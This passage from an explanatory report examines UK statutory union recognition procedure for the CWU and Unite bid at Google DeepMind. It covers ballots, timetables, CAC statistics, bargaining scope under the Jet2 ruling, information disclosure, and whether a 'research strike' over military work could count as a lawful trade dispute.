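If Google disputes that the unions have a majority, the case manager may check their membership, as at the acceptance stage. The list of workers can shrink but not grow, so the number of members the unions need can fall during the case. In a unit of 1,000 workers they would need 501 members, but if 60 workers left, they would need only 471.

Joining a union costs money every month, so it is better evidence of support than a signature on a petition. But some people join for legal advice or for help at a disciplinary hearing, and may not want a union to negotiate their pay. The exceptions partly deal with this problem. According to the Central Arbitration Committee, it must hold a ballot despite majority membership in any of these cases:

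- It is satisfied that a ballot would be in the interests of good industrial relations.
- It has credible evidence from a significant number of union members in the unit that they do not want the union to bargain for them.
- The circumstances in which people joined, or the length of their membership, raise doubts about whether a significant number of members want the union to bargain for them.

The guidance gives no figure for "significant". It also does not define "good industrial relations", so that exception is the easiest for an employer to argue. If the unions had 51% membership, Google could say that staff would accept recognition more readily after a vote. The unions could reply that Parliament made a majority sufficient, however narrow.

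Only union members' objections count towards the second exception. Opponents who never joined already count against the unions in the membership check. A member who objects can tell the CAC in confidence. The case manager can check that the person belongs to the union and works in the unit, but does not tell the panel, the employer or the union who they are.

The exception for doubtful membership is aimed at sudden recruitment drives. If the unions offered free membership in January and passed 50% in February, Google could question whether the new members understood what they were joining. Its argument would be weaker for those who joined before the May 2026 request, since they would have been members for most of a year by then.

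### How the CAC runs a ballot

The CAC first notifies both sides that it intends to hold a secret ballot. The unions then have ten working days from the notice to tell the CAC that they do not want the ballot, either alone or jointly with Google if the two sides have reached an agreement. The CAC can extend this period only if both sides ask. Once it ends, the CAC must arrange the ballot, and the unions can no longer withdraw, even if they expect to lose.

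Withdrawing at this stage does not lift the three-year bar, but a union that expected a heavy defeat might still withdraw, because losing the ballot would restart the three years and leave the union to pay half the ballot's cost.

If nobody stops the ballot, the panel appoints a "qualified independent person" to run it, choosing from bodies named in a government order. Voting must take place within 20 working days of the appointment, although the panel can extend this period. Google would have ten working days to give the CAC the names and home addresses of everyone entitled to vote. The unions could again pay to have leaflets posted to voters without seeing their addresses, and the panel would ask Google to display a workplace notice about the ballot.

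The panel chooses between a postal vote and a workplace vote, or combines them if special factors, such as the location of the workers, justify it. It has to consider cost, practicality and the risk of unfairness or malpractice at a workplace vote, and will probably also consider each side's preference. If it orders a workplace vote, it can let people on leave or off sick vote by post.

A postal ballot would suit DeepMind staff who work from home or do not want colleagues to see them voting, and it is usually cheaper. A workplace ballot is harder to forget, and most of the staff are thought to be attached to one London office. The Central Arbitration Committee used both methods at the Apple shop in Cambridge and reports that all 88 eligible workers voted. That result is a poor guide to turnout at a laboratory with more than ten times as many staff, but it shows that full turnout is possible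 in a small, hard-fought ballot.

Google and the unions would each have 15 working days to pay their half of the bill, and could challenge it at an employment tribunal.

The independent person reports the result to the CAC, which normally withholds it from both sides until the deadline for unfair-practice complaints has passed, five working days after voting ends. A complaint can make the wait much longer. The delay allows the CAC to order a new ballot over an unfair practice, which it can do only before it tells the parties the result.

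### Electronic voting

DeepMind staff could not vote online in a recognition ballot under the rules in force in early December 2026. Electronic voting became available on 25 August for other statutory union ballots, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Code of practice on industrial action ballots and notice to employers*. These include strike ballots and elections for union leaders. But the government's *Electronic and workplace balloting code of practice* does not apply to ballots conducted by the CAC.

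An earlier draft of that code covered recognition ballots. In June the government moved them to a later phase, planned for 2027, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Make Work Pay* (2026). That phase would allow fully electronic voting and hybrid voting, in which people receive their papers by post and can vote online. For now, CWU members at DeepMind could vote online on whether to strike, but they would need a paper ballot to vote on recognition.

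The change might take effect in time for a DeepMind ballot if the case continues into late 2027. However, the government has not given a month, and the law on unfair practices may need to be amended first.

### A vote of 300 to 200

Suppose 1,000 DeepMind workers are eligible to vote, 300 vote for recognition and 200 vote against. The unions win, because they have 60% of the votes cast. Before 6 April 2026 they would have lost, because they also needed the support of 40% of the whole bargaining unit, or 400 people.

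The table applies both rules to some other possible results in the same unit.

| Votes for | Votes against | Turnout | Result now | Result before 6 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 50% | Recognised | Not recognised |
| 60 | 40 | 10% | Recognised | Not recognised |
| 410 | 390 | 80% | Recognised | Recognised |
| 420 | 430 | 85% | Not recognised | Not recognised |
| 250 | 250 | 50% | Not recognised | Not recognised |

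The change gives opponents a reason to vote. Under the old rule, recognition in the first example would have failed even if the 200 people who voted against it had stayed at home. Under the new rule, their absence would let the unions win 300 to nil. Opponents need at least 300 votes to defeat 300 supporters, because a tie is not a majority. Google would therefore have to persuade sceptical staff to vote as well as to oppose recognition.

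There is no minimum turnout. The two DeepMind employees who spoke to Steinhorn hoped that more than half of the 1,200 people in the office would vote, with a majority of them in favour. That would take at least 601 votes, with 301 for recognition, or about a quarter of the office. The old rule would have required 480 votes in favour.

A union that won recognition with the votes of a quarter of the staff would have the same legal rights as one that won with three-quarters. The union with less support would probably have less influence in negotiations, because Google could reasonably doubt that most of the staff cared about the union's demands. The organisers therefore have a practical reason to want a high turnout, even though the law no longer requires one.

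Staff hired after 12 November cannot vote, so recruitment cannot dilute the unions' support, but departures can reduce it. If 40 supporters left before the ballot, the unions would lose 40 potential votes and could not replace them with votes from new recruits.

### When a ballot could take place

As of early December, the CAC was not known to have ordered a ballot at DeepMind. Even if it had accepted the application on its original deadline of 26 November and Google had agreed the bargaining unit the next day, the notice period would have run until at least 11 December.

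The table shows a fuller timetable, in which the two sides fail to agree the bargaining unit and the CAC adopts the one the unions proposed. It gives dates for acceptance on either 26 November or 14 December, because no decision was known after the first date had passed. It allows for Christmas Day, the 28 December bank holiday and New Year's Day, but not for extensions.

| Step | Working days allowed | Accepted 26 November 2026 | Accepted 14 December 2026 |
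|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on the unit end | 20 | 24 December | 14 January 2027 |
| CAC decides the unit | 10 | 12 January 2027 | 28 January |
| Notice period for the ballot ends | 10 | 26 January | 11 February |
| Voting ends | 20 | 23 February | 11 March |
| Deadline for complaints passes and the result can be released | 5 | 2 March | 18 March |

These dates assume that the panel announces the ballot on the day it decides the unit and, on the day the notice period ends, appoints someone to run it. If the panel instead accepted the application on 29 January, late in the range that recent cases suggest, the result would come in early May.

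The result could come sooner, by 16 February, if the application were accepted on 26 November and the parties agreed on the unit by 24 December. Most parties do agree on the unit. According to the Central Arbitration Committee, panels had to decide it in only 13 cases in the year to March 2026, and they upheld the union's proposal in nine of them. If the unit changed, however, the panel would have up to ten working days to repeat the entry tests, which would move the result in the first timetable from 2 March to about 16 March.

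The guidance sets no time limit for the panel to decide whether the unions have majority membership. At the Apple shop, the panel settled the unit on 26 June 2025 but did not give notice of a ballot until 19 September, 12 weeks later. The CWU and Apple then disagreed about the union's access to staff, and the panel did not appoint anyone to run the ballot until 18 February 2026. Voting ended on 18 March. The CWU had complained of unfair practices, so neither side learned the result until the panel rejected the complaint on 19 May. The case took more than a year from application to declaration.

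The new rules might have prevented some of that delay, because the parties now have to deal with access while they settle the bargaining unit. They would still have had to wait for a ruling on the complaint. If a complaint at DeepMind came on the last permitted day, 2 March in the first timetable, the panel would have until 16 March to decide and could extend that deadline.

The Apple case was unusually slow, but cases in general have been taking longer. According to the Central Arbitration Committee, the average time from application to a declaration for or against recognition rose from 16 weeks in the year to March 2023 to 19 weeks the following year. The *CAC Annual Report 2024-25* gives an average of 22 weeks for the year to March 2025. Twenty-two weeks from 12 November would be 15 April 2027.

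By comparison, a result on 2 March would come just under 16 weeks after the application. The averages also include unions that won recognition without a ballot, which skips the last seven weeks or so of the timetable, so a case with a ballot will usually take longer than average. The rules have changed since those figures were collected, and earlier access may save time, but the CAC expects more applications. If Google and the unions still disagree about the unit, a result between April and June is more likely than one in early March.

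### How recognition cases have ended

Unions have won recognition without a ballot more often than the CAC has held one. These figures cover the last four reporting years.

| Year to March | Applications received | Recognised without a ballot | Ballots held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 53 | 16 | 5 |
| 2024 | 81 | 16 | 9 |
| 2025 | 63 | 15 | 11 |
| 2026 | 76 | 16 | 11 |

The Central Arbitration Committee's reports for 2023–24 and for the following year (Central Arbitration Committee, 2025) attribute the recognitions without a ballot to majority membership. Over four years, there were 63 such recognitions and 36 ballots. Unless DeepMind's unions have far more members than the public evidence suggests, they would be following the less common route, a ballot.

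Unions also reached 19 voluntary agreements during CAC cases in the year to March 2026. This brought the number of cases in which they gained recognition without a vote to 35, equal to 46% of the applications received that year. If they had also won all 11 ballots, the figure would have been 61%. The true rate is probably between the two, though some cases begin in one reporting year and end in the next.

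All these figures reflect the old rules, so they are a poor basis for predicting the result at DeepMind. Without the likely-majority test, unions can apply with less support, and more of them may lose. But some will win ballots they would have lost under the old 40% rule. It is too early to say which effect will be larger.

The likely-majority test did not reliably predict how people would vote. The CWU passed it at Apple in June 2025, but nine months later only 17 workers voted for recognition and 71 voted against. This may be partly because the panel had added flexible workers to the unit, which the CWU had wanted to limit to permanent staff. Support may also have fallen during the long wait. A delay until the summer could be a greater risk for the DeepMind organisers than any remaining legal test.

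### After a withdrawal, a loss or a win

If Google agreed to recognise the unions before the ballot, the unions could withdraw their application alone, or both sides could send the CAC a joint notice asking it to stop. If the unions withdrew alone, relying on a promise, they would appear to lose the legal protections of an agreement for recognition, including the rule that Google could not end it for three years. They would therefore be wise to insist on the joint notice.

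If the unions lost a ballot, the CAC would declare that they were not entitled to recognition, and the three-year bar would start again. The unions would keep their members and could still represent them individually. Google could recognise the unions voluntarily at any time, although it would have little reason to after winning a ballot. Staff who wanted a say in military contracts would have to rely on publicity, resignations and petitions, as they did before the bid.

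If the unions won, the CAC would have to declare them recognised, and Google would be legally obliged to respect the result, as Bot Mutiny notes. The two sides would then have 30 working days to agree a method of collective bargaining, after which either could ask the CAC for help. The CAC would spend another 20 working days trying to bring them to an agreement and, if that failed, would specify a method itself. After a declaration on 2 March, these two periods would end in the middle of May.

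Most parties settle this stage themselves. The CAC did not have to specify a method in any case in the year to March 2026, and did so only once in the year before.

For the first three years, Google could not use the statutory procedure to end recognition. After that, Google or workers in the unit could apply for a new ballot on whether recognition should continue. If the unions had won recognition through majority membership, Google could instead apply on the ground that fewer than half the unit were still members, and a ballot would then decide. Workers very rarely apply to end recognition. The CAC received one such application in the year to March 2026, the first since 2018, and the applicant withdrew it.

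If Google reorganised DeepMind after recognition, for example by merging its teams with other parts of the company, either side could ask the CAC to decide whether the bargaining unit (the workers the unions represent) was still appropriate and, if not, to define a new one. They could do this during the first three years, but an application based only on a substantial change in the number of workers would have to wait until those years were over.

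## What recognition would oblige Google to negotiate

If the unions win recognition, Google will have to negotiate with them over pay, hours and holidays. Most of what the staff asked for in May falls outside those subjects. They want Google to end certain military contracts, set up an independent ethics body and let people refuse work on moral grounds.

Google reportedly maintains that its duty to bargain would cover only the three subjects. According to Steinhorn, the organisers hope for a broader collective agreement that would let staff withdraw from work on technology that governments could use for surveillance or the indiscriminate killing of civilians. They are relying more on their leverage over the company than on the law.

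### What the law compels and what it permits

Google's view rests on paragraph 3 of Schedule A1, which defines collective bargaining, for statutory recognition, as negotiations "relating to pay, hours and holidays". The 1999 recognition bill originally used the much wider definition in section 178 of the 1992 Act, but the government deliberately replaced it in committee. Lord Justice Underhill described this history in the Court of Appeal's judgment in *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017).

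The organisers can point to the same paragraph, which lets the parties agree, before or after the CAC declares a union recognised, to bargain over other matters. Michael Wills, the minister who introduced the change, called the three subjects "a minimalist selection, which both employer and union are likely to find restrictive". He expected the short list to encourage deals. An employer might, for example, agree to negotiate over pensions if the union accepted its proposal on time off for union duties.

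Google is right about what the law would force it to discuss. But it would be wrong to tell staff that a union could never negotiate over anything else, because Google could agree to do so voluntarily. The unions would have to persuade it, and recognition alone would give them no legal way to make it agree.

The usual starting point for a wider agreement is the list in section 178, which covers:

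- terms and conditions of employment, and physical working conditions
- hiring, suspension and dismissal
- the allocation of work or duties between workers or groups of workers
- discipline
- membership of a union
- facilities for union officials
- procedures for negotiation or consultation on any of these

Google and the unions could also agree to discuss something not on the list, such as the company's choice of customers. The list still matters because the Act uses almost the same one to define a trade dispute, and that definition helps determine which strikes have legal protection.

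### How widely the courts read the three subjects

In November 2010 the CAC declared that the airline Jet2 had to recognise the pilots' union, BALPA. The union's claim for 2014/15 included a detailed scheme for rostering pilots, and Jet2 refused to negotiate over most of it. The High Court sided with Jet2 in 2015, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in January 2017.

Jet2 argued that the three subjects covered only proposals that would give individual pilots rights under their contracts. Underhill rejected this because managers and union officials are not lawyers. They can usually tell whether a proposal is about hours but would struggle to work out whether a court would treat it as part of each pilot's contract.

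The company also tried to limit bargaining to "core" questions, such as the number of hours worked, and to exclude the procedures around them. Underhill rejected that too, because many people's pay or hours depend on a procedure or a manager's judgment, as when pay has a performance element. But he accepted that some proposals would be too remote from the three subjects, and said this was a question of degree.

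Jet2 therefore had to negotiate over how far ahead it published rosters, how pilots swapped duties and whether their days off fell at their home base. It also had to discuss a proposed joint committee to monitor the rosters. It did not have to negotiate over a rest lounge, transport to a distant starting point, temporary postings to other bases, or leave for weddings, bereavement and new children. BALPA conceded or did not contest these exclusions, so they are a weaker guide than the points the judges decided after hearing argument.

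BALPA wanted "linked rostering", which would give couples who both worked as crew the same pattern of work. Jet2 said this was about allocating duties, but Underhill held that it related to hours, because it affected when people performed their duties and not what those duties were. This distinction matters particularly for DeepMind because a researcher who refuses to work on a targeting system is objecting to the duty itself.

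The case also left open what counts as "pay", a question that could be worth a lot of money at DeepMind. BALPA had asked for a share incentive scheme, private health insurance and changes to staff travel, and Jet2 said that none of these were pay. The judges did not decide the point because it was not properly before them. If Google pays its researchers partly in shares, the unions will want to negotiate over the awards, and Google could repeat Jet2's argument. The unions could reasonably answer that shares given in return for work are pay in the ordinary sense of the word.

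### Testing the demands against both lists

The table compares the staff's main demands with the compulsory subjects and with the wider list in section 178. No court has ruled on any of these demands, so the results are predictions based on the wording of the Act and the reasoning in Jet2.

| Demand | Pay, hours and holidays | Section 178 list |
|---|---|---|
| End the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military | Outside | Outside |
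| Restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance | Outside | Outside |
| Set up an independent ethics body | Outside | Inside only if it deals with what staff must work on |
| Let individuals refuse work on moral grounds | Outside, except for effects on pay | Inside |
| Give assurances about redundancies caused by automation | Outside, except perhaps for redundancy pay | Inside |

The demand to end military use falls outside both lists because it concerns whom Google sells to. A sale can change what some employees do, but so can almost every business decision. If that were enough, a union recognised for pay could insist on negotiating over a company's whole strategy. The weapons pledge also falls outside both lists because it was a public promise about the company's products.

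The joint committee that Jet2 had to discuss is slightly similar to an **ethics body** but gives the unions little help, because BALPA's committee would have monitored hours, which were already a compulsory subject. A body that reviewed Google's contracts would have no such link to a compulsory subject. It would come closer to the section 178 list if it heard appeals from employees who objected to an assignment, because it would then be a procedure for settling disputes about their duties.

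The right to refuse is the demand that fits employment law best. It concerns what employees have to do, how managers share out work and whether they can discipline someone who refuses, all of which are on the wider list. Google would still have no duty to discuss it, because the content of someone's work is not a matter of pay, hours or holidays.

The unions might be able to bring part of the issue of military work into compulsory bargaining by proposing that nobody should receive a lower bonus for declining a military project. This would concern how Google calculates pay, and Underhill said that evaluating performance for pay could be a proper subject for negotiation. The same reasoning would cover the parts of GRAD, Google's appraisal system, that determine pay, but not appraisal in general. Google could reply that the unions were using pay to reopen an ethical argument, but the test is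 what the proposal relates to, regardless of why the unions made it.

A bonus rule would do little for an employee if Google could still dismiss them for refusing the work. To protect the job as well, the unions would need Google's voluntary agreement.

They would also need to word that agreement carefully. In *Malone v British Airways*, a 2010 case that Jet2 relied on, a collective agreement set minimum numbers of cabin crew. The judges held that individual crew members could not enforce it, because one person or a small group could then have stopped a flight. Google could argue that a few engineers with an enforceable right to refuse could likewise stop a product launch. The unions would be wise to insist that the agreement expressly state that the right is part of each employee's contract.

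The unions could seek a promise from Google to retrain people before making them redundant. Like the right to refuse, this is an ordinary subject for employment bargaining, but statutory recognition would not oblige Google to negotiate it. A separate duty to consult would help if Google proposed a large number of job losses.

### How bargaining would work

After a declaration of recognition, Google and the unions would have 30 working days to agree a method of collective bargaining, and 20 more if either asked the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) for help. The CAC can extend the second period only if both sides consent. During this time, the parties can agree almost any arrangement, such as meeting every month or putting the right to refuse on the agenda.

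If the CAC specified a bargaining method itself, it would have to take account of the model in the Trade Union Recognition (Method of Collective Bargaining) Order 2000, but it could depart from that model, and either side could propose changes. The two sides could jointly ask the CAC to stop before it specified the method.

The model sets up a joint negotiating body, usually with three members from each side. Every recognised union gets at least one seat, so the CWU and Unite would both be represented. Google's members would have to be the people who take the final decisions on pay, hours and holidays, or people with authority to make recommendations directly to them. This would partly address the union's complaint in July that senior managers had not attended the talks.

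Each year the two sides would go through these steps:

1. The unions send Google a written claim, with their reasons and main evidence.
2. The joint body meets within ten working days to discuss the claim.
3. Within another 15 working days, Google either accepts the claim in full or replies in writing. Its reply must give the cost of each part of the claim and explain the consequences for the business.
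4. The joint body meets again within ten working days of the reply.
5. If there is still no agreement, it holds a further meeting within ten working days, to which each side may bring two extra people.
6. If that meeting fails, both sides have five working days to consider asking Acas to conciliate.

A round that used all the time allowed would last 50 working days, or about ten weeks. The method does not send unresolved disputes to an arbitrator. Google could comply with it by attending the meetings and answering the claim, even if it refused to change its position.

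Google would also have to discuss its own proposals with the unions before changing any contractual term that affected pay, hours or holidays. The model does not require this for changes that do not alter the contract, so Google could probably change how it awards any discretionary bonus without consulting the unions first. The unions could then include the bonus in their next annual claim.

The 1992 Act also bars an employer from making direct offers to members of a recognised union if accepting them would take their terms out of collective bargaining. In *Kostal v Dunkley* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer broke this rule by sending its workers a pay offer before finishing the bargaining procedure. Once the procedure is exhausted, an employer can generally approach its staff directly. Google could therefore refuse a claim throughout the ten-week procedure, but it would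 have to wait until the end before offering researchers its own terms.

### What a court can enforce

A method specified by the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) has the force of a contract, but the CAC does not enforce it. If Google refused to hold the meetings, the unions could ask a court for an order of specific performance, which would require the company to follow the method. Ignoring that order would be contempt of court. The unions could not claim damages.

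No court could order Google to accept a union's proposal. When Jet2 warned that proposals from the pilots' union BALPA would damage its ability to run an airline, the Court of Appeal replied that the company was confusing the subject of negotiations with their outcome. Jet2 could refuse any proposal it thought harmful, or agree to one on the express condition that neither the pilots nor the union could enforce it.

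Google could therefore agree to discuss a right to refuse military work without giving staff a veto over its contracts, which weakens a common objection to wider bargaining. It might still have practical reasons to avoid the discussion. Each time Google rejected a union proposal, the refusal would attract publicity, and the unions could cite it when asking staff to support industrial action.

If the parties agreed a method themselves and one failed to follow it, the other could return to the CAC for help. The parties can also replace a method the CAC has specified with their own written agreement, which the courts will enforce instead. This gives the unions a reason to get any promise of wider talks into the written method. If Google agreed in that method to discuss conscientious refusals every year, it could not later decline to hold the discussion, though it could still reject the unions'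 proposals.

Enforcement can take a long time when the employer disputes what it must discuss. The CAC specified Jet2's bargaining method in May 2011, six months after the declaration of recognition. BALPA went to court in August 2014, lost after a five-day trial and won its appeal in January 2017. By then the union had been recognised for more than six years, and the judgment gave it a right to discuss most of its roster scheme but did not require Jet2 to adopt it. The DeepMind unions could rely on that ruling from the start, which should shorten any similar argument about pay or hours.

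### Information the unions could demand

An employer must give a recognised union information for collective bargaining if the union would be materially hampered without it and disclosure would be in line with good industrial relations practice. The duty covers only the subjects for which the employer recognises the union.

At DeepMind, the unions could expect to learn the salary bands, how bonuses are distributed and how many people are at each grade. They would have no general right to see Google's contracts with the Pentagon or the Israeli government, because they do not need those contracts to negotiate over pay.

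A pay claim might occasionally involve military work. If the unions asked for an allowance for staff on classified projects, for example, they could say they needed to know how many there were. Google might be able to refuse, because the Act exempts information whose disclosure would harm national security, information that someone gave the employer in confidence, and information whose disclosure would cause substantial injury to the business for reasons other than its effect on bargaining. The unions could realistically hope for, at most, a total number of staff, without the customer's name or a description of the work.

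If Google withheld information it should have disclosed, the unions could complain to the CAC, which can order disclosure. If Google still refused, the unions could ask the CAC to award better terms of employment. The CAC cannot order the publication of a contract as a punishment.

If Google agreed to bargain over more subjects, its duty to disclose information would extend to them. If it recognised the unions for the allocation of work, for example, they could ask how many projects had military users and how managers assigned people to them. Google would have to justify any refusal under one of the exemptions and could no longer say that the subject was irrelevant. For staff who want to know where their work ends up, the duty to disclose is a stronger reason to seek a wider agreement than the right to hold a meeting about the subject.

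### Consultation on redundancies and training

An employer that proposes to make at least 20 people redundant at one establishment within 90 days must consult the recognised union. Consultation must start at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if the employer proposes 100 or more redundancies. It must cover ways of avoiding the dismissals, reducing their number and softening their effects, and the employer must give its reasons in writing. If the employer fails to consult, an employment tribunal can award each affected worker up to 180 days' pay, twice the limit that applied before April 2026.

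Staff without a recognised union have similar rights, but they exercise them through representatives whom they may have to elect after the employer has announced the cuts. The CWU and Unite would already have officials, advisers and a channel to management. If Google said that AI tools had made some research jobs unnecessary, the unions could use these to press it to explain which tasks had gone and whether it could retrain the people who had done them.

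The consultation might also reveal something about military work, but only incidentally. If Google lost a defence contract and closed the team that had worked on it, Google would probably have to mention the lost business in its written reasons, but it could do so without disclosing what the system did.

The right to be consulted on training is more limited. According to the Central Arbitration Committee, an employer must consult the union on training when the committee specifies the method of bargaining. The employer must then meet the union at least every six months to discuss its training policy and plans for workers in the bargaining unit. It must send the relevant information two weeks before each meeting and take account of any written comments the union makes within four weeks of the meeting.

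Google could avoid this duty by agreeing a method with the unions, as almost all employers do. Unions that want a say in training therefore have to ask for it when they negotiate the method. At DeepMind, the training could include retraining for staff whose work AI takes over, or training on how to raise an ethical concern. Neither would give the unions a say in which customers Google accepts.

### Research strikes

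DeepMind staff would not need union recognition to hold the "research strikes" they were reportedly considering in May, in which they would stop doing work expected to improve products such as Gemini. Amazon workers in Coventry went on strike in 2023 without a recognised union.

Employees who strike usually break their contracts, and a union that calls them out would ordinarily be liable for persuading them to do so. The employer could sue for damages or, more usefully, get an injunction to stop the strike before it began. The 1992 Act protects the union from this liability if it is acting over a trade dispute and has held a valid ballot.

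A strike ballot would include only the members the union expects to take part, not everyone in the bargaining unit. It would be separate from any recognition ballot, and the 98% vote in the spring would not count because the CWU asked its members about recognition, not a strike. A majority of those voting must support the action, and the union must then give the employer at least ten days' notice.

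Small accidental errors do not necessarily invalidate the ballot. Thompsons' *P v NASUWT* describes a 2003 case in which a teachers' union mistakenly left two members out of a ballot. The other members voted 26 to nil in favour, and the union later called on the two to take part in the industrial action. The House of Lords held that the union kept its legal protection.

Researchers who stopped work on their own initiative would take a greater risk. If a union has members among them but has not authorised the action, the law generally treats it as unofficial, and those taking part cannot normally claim unfair dismissal. Even in an official research strike, staff might lose more pay than they expected. If a researcher kept attending meetings but refused to improve Gemini, Google could tell them it would not accept or pay for partial work.

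The organisers' case for such a strike is that it would be expensive for Google. Sofia Liguori, the researcher who resigned over military work, told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini need continuous maintenance. Steinhorn's interviewees also thought the technology changes too fast for new recruits to catch up easily. The expense of a strike would also give Google a strong reason to seek an injunction, so the legal question of what the strike was about could matter more than the number of researchers willing to join it.

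### Can a demand about a customer become a trade dispute?

The closest precedent is *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn*, a case about the 1977 FA Cup Final. The BBC planned to broadcast the match via a satellite over the Indian Ocean, which would have let viewers in South Africa watch it. Its technicians' union opposed apartheid and threatened to stop the transmission. The judges held that there was no trade dispute, because the union objected to who would receive the broadcast and had not raised a question about its members' terms of employment.

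Lord Denning, who presided, said the union could have asked the BBC for a clause in its members' contracts, or an accepted understanding, that they did not have to take part in broadcasts to South Africa. If the BBC had refused the clause or refused to negotiate over it, he said, "that might be a trade dispute". He also read "terms and conditions" broadly, to include practices both sides followed without writing them into the contract. The House of Lords later approved his reasoning in another case.

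Denning's suggestion separates two of the DeepMind staff's demands. "Stop selling AI to the Israeli military" concerns a customer, like the union's original objection to the broadcast, while "Do not require us to work on systems for the Israeli military" asks for a change to the employees' own obligations. The right to refuse is therefore the best legal basis for a strike. Recognition would not force Google to negotiate over it, however, because the law on compulsory bargaining covers fewer subjects than the law on strikes.

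The teachers' case supports this reading. They had refused to teach a disruptive pupil whom their school had excluded and then had to take back. Their opponents argued the law covered disputes about the rules of the job but not about a particular instruction. According to Thompsons, Lord Hoffmann held that a dispute over what workers are obliged to do is a dispute about their terms of employment. If Google told a researcher to adapt a model for a weapons programme and colleagues backed the researcher's refusal, their dispute would look much like the teachers'.

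Other rulings make Denning's route less secure. Parliament tightened the test in 1982, so a dispute must now relate "wholly or mainly" to the subjects on the list, rather than just be connected to them. *In re P (a minor by his mother and litigation friend)*, a summary of the teachers' case, cites a 1984 ruling on the stricter test, *Mercury Communications v Scott-Garner*. Telephone engineers had refused to connect a new private competitor to the national network, saying they feared for their jobs. The judges considered why the dispute existed as well as what had triggered it, and found that it was mainly a campaign against the government's policy of opening up the industry.

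A union also cannot create a trade dispute just by writing an unrelated demand as a contract term. In *Universe Tankships Inc of Monrovia v International Transport Workers Federation* (1981), a union stopped a ship from leaving port until its owners paid into a welfare fund. The House of Lords held by three to two that this demand was not connected with the crew's terms of employment. Lord Cross added that a union could not create that connection by insisting that the employer write the demand into its contracts. His remark is hard to reconcile fully with Denning's. The difference is probably whether the new term would change anything about the employees' own work.

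That difference would be easy to show for someone assigned to a military project, but much harder for most of DeepMind's staff, because the Pentagon agreement gives the military access to Gemini, the same family of models that serves ordinary customers. A researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning improves it for all of them. If staff demanded the right not to improve any model that the military might use, Google could meet the demand only by excusing them from most of their work or by giving up the Pentagon as a customer. A judge might well conclude that the demand was really meant to end the Pentagon agreement.

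Staff have said publicly that they want Google to end its military contracts, and the unions repeated this when they asked for recognition. Google's lawyers would quote those statements as evidence that a later request for a conscience clause was a pretext. To improve their position, the unions would have to make a specific proposal about members' duties, give Google a real chance to answer it, and ballot members if Google refused it. They would do better to start with staff whose managers have assigned them to military work.

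A strike mainly about pay would be much safer legally, because pay is clearly a term of employment. It could also put pressure on Google to make concessions on other issues. But the unions could not get the same legal protection just by adding a pay claim to an ethical campaign, because a court would ask what the dispute was mainly about.

A trade dispute must also be between workers and their own employer, which for DeepMind's staff is very probably Google UK Limited. If an American company in the group holds the Pentagon contract, Google UK may have no power to cancel it, and a strike to make the American company do so might have no legal protection. Google UK does decide what it requires its own employees to do, which is another reason for the unions to base any strike on the right to refuse.
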